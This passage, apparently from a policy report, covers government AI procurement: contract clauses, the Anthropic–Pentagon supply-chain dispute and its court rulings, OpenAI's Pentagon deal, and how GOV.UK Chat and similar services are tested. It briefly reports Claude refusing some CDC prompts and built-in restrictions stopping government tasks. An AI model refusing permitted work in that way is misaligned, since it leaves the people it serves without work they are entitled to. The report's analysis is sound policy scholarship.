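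GSA's clause gives the agency a summary of the system's steps, whereas the European version gives it help in providing an explanation to the person concerned. That help is easier to provide for a system that scores applications on fixed criteria than for a language model, whose developer may not be able to say which words in a prompt produced an answer. The European clauses were written for complete AI systems, and a supplier that rents its model from someone else would face the same difficulty as the small firm above.

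Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology purchases, also publishes model clauses that agencies can adapt. The clauses cover both contractors who use AI in their work and companies that sell AI systems. An agency can use them to require a consultant to disclose its use of AI and get approval for it. If Deloitte's contract had included such a term, the employment department could have simply checked whether it had approved the tools, instead of having to argue about professional standards. The term could also have alerted the department to check the references, though it would not have stopped the firm from inventing them.

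### What research on city purchasing has found

Model clauses help only when an agency has a chance to negotiate, and American cities can acquire AI without that chance. Nari Johnson and colleagues, in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), interviewed 19 employees in seven cities. They found that purchasing rules written decades ago largely determine which AI tools a city examines and who gets to ask questions about them. Staff can obtain some tools without a formal competition, for example when the tools are free or cost too little to require one. The city may then accept the vendor's terms unchanged. The study is small, and many of the employees worked in cities that had already begun to reform their purchasing, so other cities may well be less careful.

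A city that doesn't ask a vendor for records about an algorithm may have none to release to the public. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about algorithms that governments used to make predictions. They received very little information about how the algorithms worked. Some vendors claimed trade secrets, but often the governments had never obtained the relevant documents. These systems were mostly simpler than today's language models, so there were fewer technical reasons not to explain them.

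Some cities have tried to bargain together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José launched in 2023, publishes a standard contract attachment and an "AI FactSheet" for vendors to fill in with details such as a system's training data and known weaknesses. Vendors have more reason to complete a form that hundreds of agencies use than a questionnaire from one town.

### Terms for the buyer and terms for the public

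The GSA clause mainly protects the government as a customer. The rules on ownership, precedence, replacement models and decommissioning costs help the agency avoid losing data, money or bargaining power. The public gains indirectly, as taxpayers and as users of services that keep working. The ban on training protects people more directly, because prompts often contain their personal details. The definition of usage context can also protect them, for instance if it stops a company from learning that a regulator is investigating it.

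The agency's interests can conflict with the public's, most obviously when the agency is at fault. Suppose a vendor reports that a change to its model made a benefits assistant less accurate, and the assistant has already given 5,000 people the wrong deadline. The notice goes to the contracting officer. The claimants can't demand a copy because they aren't parties to the contract, and officials may prefer to fix the problem quietly.

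GSA's March draft would have written some of this secrecy into contracts. Under its terms, the government could not disclose a vendor's confidential documentation unless a specific law required it, and had no obligation to release its own test methods. There are good reasons for both rules. Vendors share more when they trust the customer, and a company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. Neither reason applies to a short public statement of which model an agency tested, when, and how often the model was wrong.

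The test for "unsolicited ideological content" doesn't fit easily into either group. An agency that wants accurate summaries already has the tests for truthfulness and bias. The extra power this test gives is mostly useful to whichever administration is in office, and it could make a vendor cautious about giving accurate answers on disputed subjects.

A contract could do more for the claimants, at modest cost, by requiring the vendor to state the dates on which a faulty version was in use. The agency could then find the affected conversations and write to the people who had them, provided it had kept the conversations and could link them to those people.

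## Who decides what the model may be used for

GSA's clause lets an agency stop using a model at any time. It is harder to say whether the company can stop the agency from using the model for purposes the company objects to. AI companies publish acceptable-use policies that list prohibited uses, and an agency that accepts a company's standard terms normally accepts the policy too. The two sides can also negotiate limits in the contract, and a legislature can set limits by statute.

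### How each kind of limit works

A company can enforce its own policy only if it can see or control what customers do. Anthropic has some ability to do both on its commercial service. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company trains Claude to follow certain values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version when Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

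Anthropic has far less control over Claude Gov, the version it makes for national security users. Once Anthropic has handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The usage policy is therefore what the court called "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

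A company's contractual rights usually take effect too late to prevent a use it objects to. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute with the government typically has to keep working and claim money afterwards. "Other transaction" agreements fall outside that process, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the agency through an integrator such as Palantir, the developer's rights may sit in a commercial agreement that the government never signed. The developer might be able to terminate that agreement, but only after the use has happened.

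A statute applies whichever model an agency uses, and a company can't waive it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 already limit what agencies may do with AI. But a court generally can't deal with a breach until someone discovers it, which is difficult when the work is secret. Lawmakers may also have failed to anticipate new tools. Congress passed the 1978 act decades before software could read and summarise millions of messages.

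### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defence platforms permitted many uses that its commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon had not treated these bans as a security problem. They were in force when its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

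In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

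In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that Hegseth also told officials to use models free from policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Those constraints could include refusals built into a model as well as contract terms. GSA's March draft would have taken a similar approach to civilian purchases, with a licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

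Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

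Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

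The Pentagon completed the formal designations on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the designation.

### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the appeals court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. MeriTalk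 reported that Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin decided almost everything in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had punished the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. The government had argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two bans had been in place for two years without complaint and no official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation.

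Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. A reply might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, and then argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing.

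The law at issue in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment that a different official should have prepared. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott.

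Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals ruling and what has happened since

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The Act refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and to someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its use.

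Anthropic argued that these words still implied hostile intent. The majority disagreed, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under this reading, Anthropic's actions counted regardless of its reasons.

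The majority then found plenty of support for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the company's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin had considered what appears to be the same dispute and thought it minor. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a comment to a software supplier, but the company had done nothing to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

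The majority worried about more than the copy of Claude already installed, and a remark at the May hearing shows why. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". The Pentagon would need that later model too, and Anthropic would decide how to train it. Testing before installation reduces this risk, as Lin observed, but it can't cover every prompt a user might send in a war.

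The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since the wording differs, but they reached conflicting constitutional conclusions about the same events. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation, and that prompt notice followed by a chance to object was enough. Hegseth's ultimatum fits this account of the motive, because it offered Anthropic a way to avoid exclusion by accepting the term. A government filing in California fits it less well. In that filing, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion.

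Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", and in her opinion she argued that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive. The incidents the majority cited might limit the ruling in later cases, but the majority's definition of a risk does not depend on them.

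On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe different threats. The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing. Morse's main evidence is that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

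For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin ruled against the president's wider ban, and GSA has since agreed to new terms with Anthropic, so civilian agencies can buy Claude again after several had stopped using it.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. The company accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point and dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later, looser policy would not automatically apply. This claim is hard to check because the company has not published the full agreement.

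Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On 2 March Altman posted amendments to the deal on X. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

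Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the amended text. Its reference to applicable laws may let the government decide what the ban covers, because the government interprets those laws. The word "intentionally" may also exclude a lot of surveillance from the ban. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign group's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could argue that it never intended to monitor them. Defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable side effects would close much of this gap.

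OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says that the model runs only in the cloud, that cleared OpenAI staff are involved, and that the company can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses its red lines. If this description is right, OpenAI has weaker written limits than Anthropic wanted but can see much more of how the model is used. It may also have more practical ability to interrupt the military's work than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, although fear of interruption was one of the Pentagon's first reasons for excluding Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI or the government would prevail if OpenAI's controls blocked a lawful request. Altman has told staff that they do not get to make operational decisions, and that he hopes good models will persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

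The war with Iran showed how little Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the war through Palantir's Maven system. In June 2026 The Next Web reported Amodei's comments on a strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. He said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His statement is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts. It also means the company could not have known whether anyone had respected its ban on autonomous weapons.

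### Governments, companies and legislatures

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, which is a good reason to leave military decisions to the government. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and supported the Pentagon's side in the appeal.

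Part of the record supports this worry. Michael told the court that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. It is hard to see how a military could plan operations that depend on such a call. Lin treated the statement as an offer to make the bans more flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions.

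The argument from democracy does not justify everything the government did. Anthropic had acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth had said there were many other suppliers. The Pentagon could therefore have kept control of its operations by ending the contract, without trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves most of the interpretation to the executive branch, even though Congress is also elected.

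Few people in the dispute deny that a company may decline to sell. Thayer accepts this, and Lin held that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor. The disagreement is over what should happen to a company that refuses. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A smaller company might not survive a comparable loss, so it would have a strong incentive to accept whatever terms the Pentagon proposed.

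A refusal also does little to protect the public if a competitor takes the work. OpenAI had a deal within hours, and Altman told employees that he expected at least one other company, probably xAI, to promise the government "We'll do whatever you want." Refusing is harder once the customer depends on the product. According to another Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders relied so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

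Tillipman describes the present system as regulation by contract, in which private agreements contain many of the rules for military AI. She thinks this is a deeper problem than whether the Pentagon or the companies should decide. The agreements bind only the parties that signed them, the public has no part in writing them, and the companies can renegotiate them in days. An officer might be allowed to use one company's model for something another company's terms forbid. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer the underlying questions.

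Contracts do have some advantages. Two parties can agree on a new term much faster than Congress can pass a law, and a developer often knows more than legislators about how its model fails. A statute would also be hard to enforce inside a classified system. These advantages matter more for Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons than for its ban on mass surveillance. The company objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability, which can change with every model, so a contract term that the parties review after each round of testing may work reasonably well. It objected to mass surveillance because the law has fallen behind. A contract with one developer can't fix that, because people need the same protection from every model the government uses.

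### Limits that the government sets on answers

The US government also sets its own limits on what models produce. In December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04 on federal purchases of large language models, which explains how agencies should apply the "unbiased AI principles" behind the disputed terms in GSA's drafts. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

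The memo relies mainly on documents from vendors. Hickok (2026) explains in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a vendor must give the agency enough information to judge how it manages risks in the model, the wider system and the application. At a minimum, the vendor must disclose inappropriate uses and supply a model, system or data card. These cards typically summarize how the vendor trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on standard tests. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

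Hickok, whose organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigned for federal rules on AI purchasing, supports the memo's aims but doubts that it can achieve them. The memo sets no minimum level of detail for the cards and does not require vendors to say where the training data came from. Under the memo, most vendors are not expected to produce all three types. One vendor could therefore submit 100 pages of test results and another a few general paragraphs, and an agency would struggle to compare them. Hickok notes that the model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

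Hickok also argues that a requirement to be truthful makes little sense because language models have no mechanism for determining facts, but this goes too far. Developers can give a model reliable sources, as GDS does, and an agency can measure how often the answers are right, as New York City's auditors did with MyCity. Neutrality is harder to measure because people who disagree about politics often disagree about which answer is neutral. An agency might test whether a model treats similar questions about two parties the same way, but someone still has to choose the questions.

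So far, there is more evidence of weak enforcement than of officials using the principles to punish a company's politics. Hickok's group and others warned OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories about South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". But as of March 2026, the administration was still expanding its use of Grok, including on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil.

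OMB memo M-26-04 requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". This was a large exception, because most leading developers already had federal contracts. Complaints about biased or false answers usually go to the vendor, so the company that made the model decides whether anything needs fixing, and the agency may never hear about the complaint. Hickok proposes sending complaints to the government or publishing them. She also wants independent tests before agencies buy. OMB's earlier purchasing memo required such tests for AI in general, but M-26-04 does not mention them.

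## How an agency can check that a model works

A model can score well on its developer's tests and still give wrong answers in an agency's service. If GOV.UK Chat's search misses the page on maternity pay, for example, even an excellent model lacks the information it needs to answer accurately. An agency therefore needs to test the complete service on questions that real users ask. It also needs to test the parts separately to find out why an answer was wrong.

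The Government Digital Service (GDS) tests the search and the question-sorting, each with its own measures, and judges finished answers on six criteria: whether they stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include all the necessary details, stay consistent and avoid embarrassing the government. An answer can pass on some criteria and fail on others, for instance by stating the general rule correctly but omitting the exception that applies to the person asking. GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, so these tests would miss a mistake on the GOV.UK page itself.

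### Ways to mark an answer

The easiest test to repeat compares the service's reply with a reference answer written in advance. For GOV.UK Chat, content designers wrote example answers, and specialists from HMRC, the tax authority, scored the chatbot's accuracy, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*.

An AI model can write many more reference answers. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used one to turn 2,781 GOV.UK pages into 22,066 questions and answers, with the questions phrased the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. To mark a reply, they split it and the reference answer into single claims. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports with how fully the reply covers the reference answer. Eleven models averaged between about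 0.75 and 0.87, but scores varied widely between questions, and models with good averages still gave some very poor answers. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions. The models couldn't search GOV.UK pages, so these scores don't predict how a complete service would perform.

Reference answers go out of date. If a deadline changes from 60 days to 30, the test will mark the correct new answer wrong until someone updates the reference answer. Majithia and colleagues expect their own benchmark to have this problem almost immediately.

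Experts who mark a model's answers can notice when one leaves out an exception, and they can judge answers that nobody anticipated. But at five minutes per answer, marking 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours, and some answers need a second marker because experts disagree.

A language model can mark answers in minutes, but it may favour its own answers or miss the kinds of errors it makes itself. Majithia and colleagues used a small Llama model as the judge and also tested it, and they warn that its score may be inflated. They compared a sample of the judge's decisions with human ones and found only minor differences, but the judge's scores were probably still too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a median score of 0.92, although its replies made about 17 more claims on average than the reference answers. If a reference answer contains 12 facts and a reply makes 29 claims, a score of 0.92 means the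 judge counted about 25 of the claims as supported by those 12 facts.

In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the service misbehave. GDS did this with the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. Users also made 508 jailbreak attempts during the two public trials, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is encouraging, but even if those attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, up to 0.6% of attacks could still succeed. A determined attacker would also try methods that the public did not.

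Live monitoring covers real questions and can catch problems that appear after launch. GDS uses software to flag possible failures for people to review, but the software can miss failures that look normal, such as a fluent answer that omits an exception.

### What the GOV.UK Chat trials found

GDS has run two public trials, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives their sizes:

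| | Web pilot | App test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 timed usability tests, 15 week-long diaries | 144 people in a speed study, 12 people observed |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Experts and automated tools marked the answers and counted one as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. This was a strict test, since GDS explains that many of the inaccurate answers covered part of the question, but an incomplete answer can still do harm. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out that an answer can come from official guidance and still be unsafe to act on because it leaves out a threshold or an exception.

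GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS does not make clear whether the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions. If it does, about 79% of in-scope questions received a fully accurate answer.

In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from 45 responses, so each has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. They are also weak evidence of accuracy. Nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, although the Government Digital Service (GDS) knew at the time that its answers needed to be more accurate. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought the answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others believed they would spot any mistake.

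GDS made several changes as a result of the trials. Some people in the web pilot had phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, so it now asks users to clarify such questions. When GOV.UK has only part of an answer, the chatbot gives that part and directs the user to the most relevant guidance. GDS also rewrote the instructions to make the model cite its sources and stop inventing links. It avoided fixes for individual questions because a tool that covers so many pages needs improvements that work across all of them.

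Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS could show the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but it would need to redesign some of its safety checks.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has published much less about the chatbot's performance since its release. In May 2026, after the first 15,000 questions, GDS reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but gave no figures. If accuracy was still 90% and the chatbot answered every question, about 1,500 answers would have been wrong or incomplete. A GDS post in August describes design changes but gives no new accuracy figure.

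The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the live service that May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about bank interest and a wrong one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they did not need to repay their winter fuel payment. Only later did the answer mention that they would have to repay it if other income took them above the £35,000 threshold. LITRG's results suggested accuracy below 90% on tax, though its sample was small. Tax is one of the three subjects people ask GOV.UK Chat about most, so an average across all topics could overstate the service's accuracy.

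Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The published trial results cannot support this claim because they include no accuracy figure for helpline staff. Comparing the chatbot with staff is still sensible, since people who do not use it may phone a helpline that also makes mistakes.

In March 2026, an MP asked how the separate GOV.UK assistant built with Anthropic had affected accuracy, satisfaction and call volumes. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records Murray's reply that the pilot would end soon and the government would then evaluate it.

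### How many questions are enough

Suppose an agency asks its chatbot 1,000 randomly chosen questions and gets 50 wrong answers, an error rate of 5%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the chatbot answers a million questions a year, it would get about 50,000 wrong, but the margin of error alone means the number could be between about 36,000 and 64,000.

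An agency needs many more test questions to detect a small change than a large one. If a new version of the model raised the error rate from 5% to 6%, a million answers would contain 10,000 more errors. The agency would need to test each version on about 8,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 1,000 questions per version, it would detect the rise only about one time in six.

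The agency can save work by putting the same questions to both versions. If 2% of answers change from right to wrong in the new version and 1% change from wrong to right, about 2,400 questions are enough to detect the drop in accuracy. At five minutes an answer, experts would still need 200 hours to mark each version, which is why agencies want to use models as judges.

These calculations allow only for chance in the choice of questions. They don't correct for a poor selection, such as questions that staff wrote in perfect official English. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines this problem. According to Future Ethics' summary of the report, evaluators often confuse a model's accuracy on the test questions with its accuracy in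 general. The report proposes statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from.

An overall error rate also gives a wrong office phone number the same weight as a wrong appeal deadline. To measure how well its chatbot handles a particular subject, such as tax or deadlines, an agency needs a large enough sample of questions on that subject alone.

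### When the model changes

In its October 2025 transparency record, the Government Digital Service names the exact model it tested, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company gave two months' notice before retiring this version from its own service in June 2026. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4* gives 14 October 2026 as this version's end date on Amazon Bedrock, where requests to it now fail. The service behind the 90% accuracy figure very probably used this model. If so, nobody can run that exact service any more.

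Cloud hosts give some assurance about how long a model will stay available. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a guarantee, for older models, of at least 12 months on Bedrock from launch. An agency that spent four of those months on testing might have had only eight months of guaranteed use.

A newer model is usually better on average, but it may respond differently to instructions the agency wrote for the old one. It might interpret an instruction more literally, give longer answers or leave out a caveat that the old model included. In GOV.UK Chat, the model that writes the draft answers also appears to check them, so replacing it could change both the mistakes it makes and its chance of catching them. If an update corrects 60 answers out of 1,000 and makes 40 others wrong, overall accuracy improves, but the agency still needs to know whether any of the 40 misstate a benefits deadline.

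An agency can keep a fixed set of important questions and run it before every model switch, for instance during the trial period that GSA's contract clause provides for.

A service can also change while the model stays the same. GOV.UK's pages change daily, and an agency can rewrite the model's instructions overnight. The US government's America.gov chatbot initially contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Within about two days of its launch on 29 September 2026, it had stopped answering some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). A test from launch day would by then have given the wrong idea of how it handled politics.

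### Relying on other people's tests

Few agencies can rerun a test of thousands of questions for every update, so many look to vendors for evidence. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition. They scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

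The 39 vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

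The FactSheets are public and searchable, so vendors have good reason to treat them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Detailed answers could also help competitors or create legal risk, and the coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete. An official can still use a blank performance field as a prompt to ask the vendor about performance. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as proof of quality, and that agencies should combine it with hands-on or third-party tests.

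GDS's transparency record has a similar gap. Its section on model performance describes how GDS tests GOV.UK Chat but gives no results, and the test questions are not public. GDS published the 90% figure in a blog post five months later.

Agencies can compare models using public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, but these rarely resemble government work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. No benchmark met all of its criteria: following a process of connected tasks, using realistic work, covering the public sector, and reporting both cost and fairness. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both.

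An AI model classified the papers, and the researchers labelled 54 themselves to check it. The model agreed with them completely on cost but poorly on whether a benchmark followed a process. It also identified fewer public-sector benchmarks than they did, so it may have missed some. The main result probably still holds, because almost no paper reported both cost and fairness. An agency can still combine several benchmarks and work out costs from its own bills. Fairness is harder to add later, because the agency needs test questions that reflect different groups of people.

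The City of Amsterdam has built its own comparison of more than 30 models in Dutch. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) consulted nine city experts, interviewed 18 staff and surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. They chose six measures: factual accuracy, honesty about limits, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. Even technical staff struggled to interpret raw benchmark scores, so the city converts the accuracy and honesty scores to ratings from 1 to 5.

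No model did best on every test. The sharpest contrast was on a 530-prompt honesty test, which included prompts with false premises or missing information. GPT-5 had the highest score for factual accuracy but acknowledged its limits on only 14% of the honesty prompts, the lowest share of any model. The older GPT-4o did so on 43%. A benefits service might be safer with a model that is slightly less accurate but more likely to flag missing information.

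Amsterdam's scores are still a rough guide. GPT-4o translated the accuracy questions from English, and the researchers turned off or minimised the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered GPT-5's scores. They also did not test how well the models answer from the city's own documents. Samson and colleagues recommend using the comparison to draw up a shortlist and then testing those models on the actual task.

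### Who should run the tests

GDS can investigate an error in GOV.UK Chat better than an outsider can, because it has the stored question, the prompt and the passages used to generate the answer. But it also wants the project to succeed, and it chooses the test questions, the marking standard and which results to publish. A small council may have the same conflict of interest without GDS's expertise.

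A central tester can spread the cost of testing across many agencies. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 US agencies were using GSA's USAi platform to try out and compare models in June 2026, and 16 more were due to join by the end of the year. Under a memorandum with GSA, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will provide testing tools, advise on benchmarks and help to test models in real federal workflows. For those tests to cover more than the model, the centre will need each agency's exact model version, instructions, documents and typical questions.

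Central testing has its own weaknesses. GSA is not a neutral examiner, because it negotiates the government's AI deals and wants agencies to adopt AI faster. The methods are also immature. NIST acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has since launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that interpret images.

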